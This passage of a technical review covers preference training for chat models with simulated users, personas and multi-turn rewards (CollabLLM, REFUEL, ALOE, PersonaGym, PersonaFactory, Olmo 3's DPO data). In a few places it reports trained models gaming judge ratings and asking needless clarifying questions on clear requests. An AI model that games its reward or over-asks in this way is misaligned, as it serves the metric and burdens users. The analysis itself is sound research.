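|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.30 | 2,400 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| A, second | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| A, third | 0.20 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| B, first | 0.50 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| B, second | 0.45 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| B, third | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Reply A averages 0.57 and reply B 1.06, so B becomes the chosen response with a score margin of about 0.50. Running only one simulation per reply could have reversed the label, because B's third conversation scored lower than A's second. Two thirds of the margin comes from the interactivity rating.

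### How far to look ahead

Simulating every conversation to its end would take too many model calls, so Wu and colleagues stop after a fixed number of further turns, the look-ahead window $w$, which they set to 2. Each turn takes one call to the simulator and one to the assistant, so simulating three two-turn continuations of a reply takes 12 calls, and rating them takes at least three more. Comparing two replies therefore takes at least 30 calls, whereas a single-turn judge could do it in one or two. At 30 calls each, the roughly 7,500 turns in CollabLLM's three training sets would need over 220,000 calls.

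The training library verl includes an open-source version of the method, described in its *Recipe* (2025). This version updates the model with GRPO instead of DPO, so the number of calls grows with the group size.

An ablation on the document task compared look-ahead windows of one, two and three turns with three rewards without look-ahead: a judge's helpfulness rating, task success alone, and the full score applied to the reply itself. Longer windows generally did better, and Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise between quality and computation. However, the documents improved only slightly, with BLEU scores for all six rewards within about 1.5 points of each other.

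Three simulations per reply also leave a lot of noise in the labels. Suppose two replies to a maths question are equally good, and each leads to a correct answer half the time. With three simulations per reply, their success rates will differ by 0.31 on average. In CollabLLM's maths data, the average gap between chosen and rejected replies was 0.32 (0.86 against 0.55). Most problems are probably less evenly balanced, so the labels can't all be due to chance. But the paper describes no minimum gap, and in some of its pairs the chosen and rejected replies must be about equally good.

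### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini play the user. Their prompt gave the simulator the user's goal and told it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once satisfied. The tasks were to recreate 100 articles from the website Medium and to solve 600 coding problems and 200 hard maths problems.

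The table's figures are percentages, except for the token counts. "Prompted" is the untrained model with instructions to ask questions and offer guidance. Online DPO starts from the offline DPO model.

| Model | Document BLEU | Document interactivity | Code pass rate | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 3.40 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2.90 |
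| SFT | 35.2 | 68 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 2.88 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 2.40 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 2.37 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 2.59 |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is a relative gain over the prompted model, averaged across the three tasks. In maths, online DPO solved 33 of the 200 problems, compared with 25 for the prompted model and 22 for the base model. It solved only two more than offline DPO, so the maths results are little evidence that the extra online stage helped. Prompting alone accounts for more than half of online DPO's BLEU gain over the base model. The trained models seem to reach their answers with less text, since maths conversations became about 30% shorter.

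### The study with 201 crowd workers

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with real users, which is rare among these pipelines. They paid 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the base model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. The workers didn't know which one they were using.

The paper reports that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the base model. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users gave their document a 9 or 10 out of 10, against 39.3% of the base model's users. The paper also reports that CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than the base model's users and 15.6% less than the prompted model's. One participant liked that the assistant asked questions "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having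 to repeat information.

This is good evidence that the training can help people write, but the study's rules suited an assistant that asks questions. Before the chat, the workers answered at least six questions about their plans. The instructions told them to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. They had to complete at least eight exchanges, so nobody could stop early after getting a good first draft. These conditions resemble the simulator's, where the user knows a good deal about what they want, reveals it gradually and cooperates.

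Many users haven't decided what they want. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of users whose goals start out vague and become specific only when the assistant asks about the right detail or shows a suitable example. A user who wants "a unique tone" can't say which tone until they have read a draft that is too emotional. CollabLLM did worse in this setting than the models they trained, which they attribute to clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The simulator follows their theory of how people form goals, so its design partly determined this result. Still, the simulator covers a common situation that CollabLLM's leaves out.

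### Clarifying questions labelled by later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi had already used simulated later turns to label questions in 2024, in a setting where success is easier to check. They used short factual questions that annotators had answered differently. A question that mentions "football", for example, may have one answer if the reader means soccer and another if they mean American football.

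Each accepted answer $y_i$ stands for one simulated user, who wants that answer. The model proposes a clarifying question, each user replies to it, and a second model uses the reply to predict an answer $\hat{y}_i$. With $k$ users, the question's score is the share who get what they wanted:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user gets the same answer. If three users each want a different answer, a direct answer can score at most 1/3, while a question that separates them can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model gets no credit for a question that leaves users no better off.

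The most useful experiment compared ways of labelling the same pairs of clarifying questions. One method used an ordinary reward model trained on single-turn preferences, and another used the outcomes of simulated conversations. The table shows F1, which measures how closely a model's answers match the accepted ones, on 1,960 test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
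| Direct answers (SFT) | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Clarifying questions (SFT) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

DPO with labels from simulated outcomes improved on SFT by five to seven points on all three models, while DPO with labels from the single-turn reward model gave mixed results. Since the pairs were the same, the labels must explain the difference. But the simulation labels had two advantages. They took later turns into account, and they used the correct answers, which the reward model never received.

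The simulated users also knew the answers, unlike most people who ask a question. In the tests, GPT-4 received the target answer and wrote the user's reply to the clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give a strong hint. This may be why, even on unambiguous questions, Llama 3's F1 was higher when it asked a clarifying question (42.9) than when it answered directly (31.2).

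The method is better at teaching a model what to ask than when to ask. The models in the table either always ask a clarifying question or never do. Another version learned to choose whether to ask, but its F1 scores were lower, at 24.3 to 29.1. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choices.

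### REFUEL: learning the size of the difference

A preference pair records which reply led to the better conversation, but not by how much. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduce REFUEL, which keeps this information. The current policy $\pi_t$ talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn and writes two replies, $y$ and $y'$. It then finishes the conversation once from each. A reward model scores the complete conversations $s$ and $s'$, and training minimises

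$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ell(y) - \ell(y')\Big] - \Big[r(s) - r(s')\Big]\right)^2, \qquad \ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_t(y \mid h)},$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves in each round.

If the conversations score 0.7 and 0.2, and $\eta$ is 1, the two log-ratios should differ by 0.5. The probability of the first reply relative to the second is then about 1.65 times what it was before. If the scores are nearly equal, the target is close to zero. DPO would receive the same label in both cases.

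The derivation follows DPO's, but replaces the reward for a single response with the expected final score of the conversation. The score of one simulated ending is a noisy but unbiased estimate of it, and regression over many examples averages out the noise.

REFUEL also has the policy write the earlier assistant turns in each conversation. In CollabLLM's offline pairs, GPT-4o wrote those turns, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. Gao, Zhan and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

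Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 conversations. The figures are win rates at each turn, in per cent.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| DPO on existing histories | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
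| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

The REFUEL model was well behind the 70-billion-parameter model at the start of conversations but overtook it at turns four and five. The DPO version also simulated each conversation to the end, but it started from histories in the dataset, and its advantage disappeared by the last turn. A closer comparison applied REFUEL's regression loss to the dataset histories. That version averaged 54.2% across the five turns, compared with 56.6% for REFUEL, so having the model generate its own histories seems to help a little.

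Wu and colleagues argue that CollabLLM differs from earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, because it estimates the effect of a reply instead of learning from completed conversations. This distinction doesn't fit REFUEL well, since REFUEL also simulates what happens after two alternative replies to the same history. The two methods differ more clearly in their scoring and loss.

### What the interactivity score rewards

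CollabLLM's judge gives its highest rating to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and its lowest to one that asks few. The reward formula weights this interactivity rating the same as task success. On the document task, online DPO raised BLEU by 0.046 and interactivity by 0.46, both on scales from 0 to 1. Training can evidently increase the reward much faster by raising the judge's rating than by improving the document.

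The trained model asks for clarification too often in at least one test. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the base model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much an unnecessary one annoys the user, which the reward reflects only through the token penalty.

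*Ask to Be Sure* replaces the judge's rating with a measure of how much the assistant learns. It asks the assistant for a list of films several times before and after the user's answer, and computes the entropy of the recommendations, which is higher when the lists vary more. The reward is the fall in entropy. In one example, two replies scored 0.9 and 0.8 on interactivity, but the first reduced entropy by 1.73 bits and the second by 0.73.

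The effect on trained models was smaller. On ReDial, a dataset of conversations about films, the untrained model recommended the right film in 25.4% of simulated conversations. DPO with CollabLLM's reward raised this to 30.0%, and DPO with the entropy reward raised it to between 31.6% and 32.8%. Unlike CollabLLM's reward, the entropy reward can be computed without the correct film. Its weakness is that an assistant can become more certain of a bad recommendation.

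### Training and testing on the same kind of user

Except for its crowd-worker study, CollabLLM's main results come from tests in which a prompted model plays the user, as in training. A policy could do well in these tests by learning patterns specific to the simulator. Zhang, Knox and Choi partly guarded against this by training with a fine-tuned simulator and testing with GPT-4, though both had access to the answer the user wanted.

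CollabLLM's gains also shrank on a different model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the offline DPO training with Gemma-3-4B. Maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and BLEU rose only from 32.2 to 33.1. Gemma was already much better at the maths task than Llama, but it could still improve, since the paper's online method reached 91.5%.

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma with GRPO against a prompted simulator. Maths accuracy rose to 89.3%, but BLEU fell to 26.1 and document conversations grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. They blame simulators that accept wrong answers or give away the solution. Training with a fine-tuned simulator avoided the damage, with a BLEU score of 34.6. However, that simulator's training conversations came from a larger model playing the user, and the tests also used simulated users, so the result doesn't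 establish that either simulator behaves like a person. The choice of simulator seems to matter for real users as well. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), people preferred an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time.

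## Personas as a source of varied preferences

A language model told only to "act as a user" tends to play much the same person each time. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes this averaged user as monolingual, wordy and uniform in style. Preference pairs from such a simulator repeat a single set of preferences. Developers try to avoid this by giving the simulator a different persona for each conversation, hoping that its messages and choices will vary as people's do.

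### Opposite labels for the same two replies

Suppose a user asks how to start running. Reply A is a five-line weekly plan. Reply B explains why beginners get injured, then builds up the plan step by step. One persona is a courier who types in fragments and wants answers without reasons. The other is a retired biology teacher who distrusts unexplained instructions. The courier prefers A and the teacher prefers B, and both labels are correct.

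If the policy can't tell the two users apart, these labels conflict. Let $z$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of A and B, and suppose a share $s$ of the simulated users prefers A. The average DPO loss is then

$$-s \log \sigma(z) - (1-s)\log \sigma(-z),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(z) = s$. With an even split, $z$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. With a 70/30 split, $z$ is about 0.85, so training pushes the policy towards A for everyone, including the 30% who prefer B.

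The policy therefore needs some information about the user. RLHI gives the persona to both the policy and the reward model, while in other pipelines the policy has to infer the user's preferences from the conversation.

Personas don't guarantee varied preferences. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) report in *PersonalLLM* that prompting a model with broad attributes, such as a user's race or preferred response length, produces more uniform preferences than people have. They instead build their simulated users from a set of existing reward models. These simulated users can choose between replies but can't write messages.

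### ALOE: two replies at every turn

*Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALOE, a dataset of over 3,000 conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply at each turn. GPT-4o generated 330 profiles, which cover details such as jobs, families and hobbies, and 71 personalities. A filter discarded any new description too similar to an existing one. Randomly combining profiles with personalities gave 3,310 personas.

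1. GPT-4o plays the persona and writes a message, revealing its profile a little at a time.
2. A second prompt lists the traits that the user has revealed so far.
3. One model writes the preferred reply from the message and this list. Another writes the rejected reply from the message alone.
4. The conversation continues from one of the two replies, picked at random, for up to ten turns.

The simulated user never compares the replies. Instead, the pipeline labels the reply written with knowledge of the user's traits as preferred, which is correct if that knowledge improved the reply. But the prompt for the preferred reply also asks for a concise answer, and the judge that scores the trained models is told to reward concise replies, so a model could score higher just by learning to be brief.

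The table gives the judge's scores for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over 100 test personas.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 4.70 | 3.81 |
| SFT on rejected replies | 3.80 | 4.35 | 4.16 |
| SFT on preferred replies | 4.12 | 4.83 | 4.57 |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs | 4.05 | 4.98 | 4.76 |

The full training raised the model's score by 1.18 points at the first turn but only 0.28 at the last. The maximum score of 5 explains some of this drop, but the gain should have grown as the user revealed more if the model had mainly learned to infer preferences during a conversation. Much of the early gain seems to come from a general conversational style, since SFT on the rejected replies, which involved no persona information, already raised the score by 0.93 at the first turn.

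DPO added 0.19 points over SFT on the preferred replies with one base model, but only 0.02 with another. The preference pairs helped more in later tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, report 73.2% accuracy on ALOE for SFT and 78.4% for DPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2% with SFT and 64.3% with DPO. The same comparison on PersonaChat, an older dataset, gave 49.4% and 51.3%, so the benefit depends heavily on the test.

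ALOE is also becoming too easy as a benchmark. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025), Qwen3-8B reached 4.70 by the tenth turn with no special method. *LikeBench* (2025) criticises ALOE for describing users with coarse keywords such as "extroverted" and for testing only a single session. Zhang and colleagues made a harder version, on which DPO scored 49.6%. In it, the assistant has to ask for what it needs to know because the conversation doesn't reveal it.

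### Real and artificial rejected examples

A user's own writing is an obvious chosen response, but it's less obvious what to reject. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two options for Amazon book reviews, using Llama 2 7B. DPO reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.360 with other users' real reviews as the rejected responses and 0.332 with model-written reviews, compared with 0.308 for SFT alone.

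The likely reason is that a real review and a model-written one differ in many ways unrelated to this particular user. The policy can reduce its loss by moving away from typical model text, without learning what sets the user apart. When the real review is compared with another customer's, both are written by people, so more of the difference between them comes from the individuals.

DPO with model-written negatives lowered ROUGE-1 on the paper's three other tasks. Compared with the SFT model it started from, scores fell from 0.367 to 0.249 for scientific abstracts, from 0.441 to 0.327 for product reviews and from 0.224 to 0.164 for news headlines.

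But model-written negatives aren't always worse than real ones. Two earlier methods for building pairs, CoPE and DICE, scored higher on the book reviews with model-written negatives. So did Jin and colleagues' method, which scored 0.386 with them and 0.375 with real ones. In its standard form, this method samples ten texts from the SFT model, scores them by their word overlap with the user's real text, and takes both the chosen and the rejected response from the ten. Since a model wrote both, the policy can't use authorship to tell them apart.

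The comparison favors this method because it selects pairs with the same kind of score that the test uses. On METEOR, another measure of overlap, it did worse with model-written negatives (0.299 against 0.344). The results still suggest that the rejected response should resemble the chosen one in everything except what this user cares about. For ALOE, the rejected response would be a reply to the same message, written under the same instructions but for a different persona.

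### PersonaGym: users who stop or continue

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes PersonaGym, a system that generates conversations with simulated users, and PersonaAtlas, a dataset made with it. Each conversation goes through five steps.

1. Draw a persona, a list of traits such as profession, attitude to risk and preferred answer length, and hide some of them at random. Real conversations never reveal everything about a user either.
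2. Have a model turn the remaining traits into a preference specification, a written prompt for the simulated user.
3. Take a request from a public dataset and, half the time, rephrase it in the persona's voice.
4. Add noise to some messages. The mildest kind is typos and casual wording. A stronger kind removes details, such as a budget, or refers vaguely to "last time". The strongest makes the request ambiguous or contradictory.
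5. Let the assistant answer. The simulated user either stops, satisfied, or sends a follow-up, which may also receive noise.

The label for turn $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user stops after the reply,} \\ 0 & \text{if the user sends a follow-up.}\end{cases}$$

In one conversation, a user asks for a review of a popular television series, and the assistant reviews *Breaking Bad*. The user then asks for scene examples without major spoilers, and later objects that one example gives away too much. The first two turns therefore get a label of 0.

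PersonaAtlas contains about 2,000 personas and over 10,000 conversations. Each conversation takes about 17,700 tokens to generate, which costs about 25 cents at GPT-5.2 prices. Human annotators accepted the stop-or-continue label in 89% of the cases they checked.

A persona may ask a follow-up even after a good answer, because its traits include how often it likes to ask further questions. A curious persona could therefore give a good answer a 0 where a less curious one would have stopped. Some personas also have conflicting wishes. One published example combines "exhaustive detail" with "answer only".

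### How PersonaAtlas becomes a training signal

PersonaAtlas labels single turns, so it isn't a set of preference pairs. Ma and colleagues use it to train a model that reads a user's past conversations, writes a profile of the user and then rewrites their new request. An assistant that stays unchanged answers the rewritten request. After SFT on examples from GPT-5.2, the rewriter trains with GRPO on the reward

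$$R = \lambda_{\text{prof}}\, r_{\text{prof}} + \lambda_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{prof}}$ is a judge's rating of how well the inferred profile matches the true persona, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to the rewritten request over the answer to the original one, and 0 otherwise. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

The paper presents the stop-or-continue labels as supervision for reinforcement learning, but they don't appear in this reward. They have an indirect effect because the past conversations include the follow-up messages. The comparison behind $r_{\text{task}}$ is closer to a preference pair, because a model that knows the persona judges two answers to the same request. A developer could store these pairs and train on them with DPO.

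With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, the rewriter raised the judge's personalisation score from 5.41 to 7.20, while the task completion score fell from 8.48 to 8.26. Putting the past conversations in the prompt instead raised personalisation to 6.94, about 85% of the gain, but lowered task completion to 7.89. The main benefit of the training may be personalising answers with less harm to their content.

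The paper also reports gains of 1.6 to 1.9 points on a "real-world" test set. To make this set, 99 people followed given profiles to edit the user's side of conversations that the pipeline had generated. The set is a useful check on wording, but the preferences still came from the personas.

### PersonaFactory: the same request in another voice

PersonaGym's simulated users develop a conversation as they go, so changing the persona changes what they ask for as well as how they ask. PersonaFactory instead keeps the requests from existing conversations, many of them from WildChat, and rewrites the user's messages in a persona's style. A model then writes new replies to suit that user. The stored conversation leaves out the persona, so a model trained on it has to infer the user's style from the messages.

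The result is a bank of 743,010 personas and about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Each persona has a background (age, region, occupation) and a writing style, including punctuation, typos, emoji and switching between languages.

Doan and colleagues tested four amounts of persona information on 800 prompts. PersonaHub and SynthPAI are earlier persona collections whose formats they imitated.

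| Persona format | Words | Style adopted (%) | Request kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1 | 99.8 |
| PersonaHub | 13 | 5.5 | 99.8 |
| SynthPAI | 83 | 43.5 | 98.0 |
| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2 | 96.1 |

A one-line persona barely changed how the user wrote. Most of the improvement seems to come from describing the user's writing habits, since a free-text description with the same content and length matched PersonaFactory's structured format on style. The structured format kept the request more often. In a stricter check of the full dataset, only about three quarters of the rewritten messages kept exactly the same request. The others mostly kept its core but added, dropped or changed details.

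PersonaFactory doesn't contain preference pairs, but its fine-tuning experiment is relevant to making them. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the original conversations and on the restyled ones. The model trained on restyled data had similar results on most capability benchmarks and adapted its style more closely to the user. But restyling the user's messages while keeping the old replies made the model worse at following instructions, so a pipeline that swaps personas should also generate new replies.

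### Stereotypes and repeated habits

The models that wrote PersonaFactory's profiles produced stereotypes when they could choose an occupation to match a region. Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, and those from Eastern Europe and Asia tended to be farmers. Doan and colleagues now draw the occupation from a list of 575, independently of the region. A judge model flagged only 0.2% of the resulting profiles for more than trivial stereotyping.

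Independent sampling fixes the clearest problem, but the generator still derives a persona's writing style from their age, education and native language, which could bring back stereotypes about how older or less educated people write. Independent sampling also removes real regional differences in employment, so the personas no longer represent the working population of any country.

Simulated users can also overdo the style they are given. Those in PersonaFactory use greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real users do. Lowering the probability of each quirk had no consistent effect. Limiting each message to two such markers worked better, and Doan and colleagues recommend this, although they generated the released conversations without the limit. Judge models are unlikely to catch the excess, because one preferred restyled messages to real WildChat messages 67.6% of the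 time and the real ones 17.6% of the time.

Repetition can be harder to measure when it lies in the structure of a message. PersonaAtlas has less repetition than ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as measured by Self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a collection overlap (0.056 against 0.107). Yet in its published examples, a persona over 60 begins their second message with "This is helpful, but", one under 18 with "This helps—but", and one aged 25 to 34 with "Nice checklist—but". These are only a few examples, but the personas differ in almost every trait and still complain in the same polite way. Preference pairs built from such messages would give the policy little training on users who are curt, angry or unclear about what went wrong.

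### Believable users in the wrong proportions

A set of simulated users can include too many of one kind even if each one is believable. In preference training, a policy that can't identify the user learns what the majority prefers. If 70% of simulated users want short answers but only 30% of real users do, the policy will learn to give short answers, which most real users don't want.

One remedy is to match the personas to census data. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, drew 1,000 personas from a census-aligned pool and simulated a week of daily activities for each. Their assistant decides when to offer help unasked, and the data covers preferences about timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and context. The assistant first learns general patterns from the simulated population through SFT. It then adapts to its owner on the device, using simple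 feedback to adjust its internal activations.

In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalised assistant more often, and their satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions. This is encouraging evidence for starting with simulated people and using real feedback for the rest. But the study compared the assistant with untuned and direct-response versions, so it doesn't show how much the census matching contributed.

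Matching age or occupation doesn't ensure that the simulated users behave like the population. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Personas*, measured behaviour directly. They labelled whole conversations on 12 attributes, such as the user's intent, brevity, politeness and persistence after an error, and compared the resulting distributions with those of reference conversations. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

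$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, m\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, m\big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

Two samples of reference conversations had an average divergence of 0.026. The best of seven existing generation methods, most of them based on personas, scored 0.234.

The paper's own method, GroupPersona, sorts the reference conversations into about 70 to 100 groups by behaviour and writes a profile of each. It then generates conversations from each group in proportion to how common that group is. This lowered the divergence to 0.177, while random groups gave 0.245, so grouping by behaviour helped. But it closed only a little over a quarter of the gap to the 0.026 baseline. GroupPersona also used population statistics that the other methods had no access to.

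Liu and colleagues compared conversations but did not compare assistants trained on them. Suh and colleagues come closer to that comparison with a controlled test that adds personas to role-playing simulators. In Liu and colleagues' study, a judge model gave the reference conversations an average quality score of 6.9, but four of the persona-based methods scored between 8.1 and 8.7. Filtering synthetic data to keep only the highest-scoring conversations could therefore make the simulated users even less like the people they are supposed to represent.

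## Simulated conversations in the preference data of Olmo 3

Most of the pipelines described so far are research experiments that train a model on one kind of preference pair. Commercial developers mix many kinds and rarely publish the mixture. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published its mixture for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It also released the weights, data and code for every stage, so other researchers can retrain the model on part of the data and measure its effect.

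In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues trained the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, with SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3 and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.1% to 79.6%.

### Three sources of pairs

The table shows the approximate make-up of the data, as reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), who later retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on parts of the data.

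| Source | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 125,000 | Answer from Qwen3-32B | Answer from Qwen3-0.6B |
| Judge model | 125,000 | Answer that GPT-4.1 rates best | Answer that GPT-4.1 rates worst |
| Simulated conversations | 10,000 | Last reply from a strong model | Last reply from a weak model |

The pipeline labels the size-based pairs without a judge. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer is always marked as chosen. Some labels will be wrong, because the small model occasionally gives the better answer.

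To build the judged pairs, Ettinger and colleagues first updated the institute's older recipe with a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers. Training on this data gave an average score of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from the old data. They suspected that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers barely differed. Adding weak models to the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

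Size-based pairs alone gave an average score of 57.6, and the two sources together gave 60.4. About 70% of that improvement came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. This makes the higher average weaker evidence that the two sources complement each other.

### Self-talk and synthetic context

Ettinger and colleagues made the simulated conversations by extending single prompts from the preference data of Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the same institute as Olmo 3. They used two methods, with 5,000 prompts each.

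In self-talk, the prompt opens the conversation.

1. A model answers the prompt.
2. A model plays the user and writes a follow-up request, such as "Make it cheaper".
3. The exchange continues in this way for as many turns as the developer wants.
4. A strong model and a weak model each reply to the last user message. The strong model's reply becomes the chosen response.

In synthetic context, the prompt comes last.

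1. A model writes paraphrases of the prompt, or related questions that make sense on their own, such as "What is the weather like in Norway in May?"
2. A model answers each of them.
3. The pipeline places these exchanges before the original prompt, as if the user had asked them earlier.
4. A strong model and a weak model each answer the original prompt, and the pipeline labels the answers as in self-talk.

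The two models are either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. With either method, the chosen and rejected versions share every earlier turn and differ only in the last reply. If earlier replies differed too, one version might have the better second reply and the other the better third, and a single label couldn't record both preferences.

Only self-talk simulates a user who reacts to the assistant. In synthetic context, the model writes the user's questions without seeing the answers, so the conversation can't drift off topic, but the user also can't complain or ask for a shorter answer. Unlike CollabLLM, neither method scores a reply by what the user does next. The label comes from the difference between the two models, and the simulated user only provides the context.

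### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The size-based labels rest on an idea that Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, set out a few months earlier. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ for which

- the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it doesn't help or even does harm, but
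- preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the same three-heading answers were labeled chosen and two-heading answers rejected, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. The experiment supports the hypothesis but also shows that DPO can push a trait far beyond anything in the data.

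Geng and colleagues ran a more realistic test, starting from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model after SFT. In the original recipe, large models wrote the answers and GPT-4o rated them, and the ratings cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced the large models and GPT-4o with two small models from the same family. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
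|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs scored as well as training on the expensive ones. When GPT-4o relabelled the small-model pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a similar score of 62.9.

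Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. A classifier is a vector $\theta$ that labels an input by which side of a boundary it falls on, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true vector $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply the chosen and rejected labels. When they agree on an input, the two labels cancel and the student learns nothing from it. Averaged over all inputs, the training step points in the direction

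$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the chosen and rejected teachers' angles with $\theta^*$, the component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, which harm the student if they align with its own errors. This seldom happens when the teachers are drawn at random in a high-dimensional space. With an 80% accurate student, teachers at 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student.

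Large and small language models may differ in consistent ways unrelated to quality, and preference training can teach the student these differences too.

### Where the gain stops

To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the average rating gap until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

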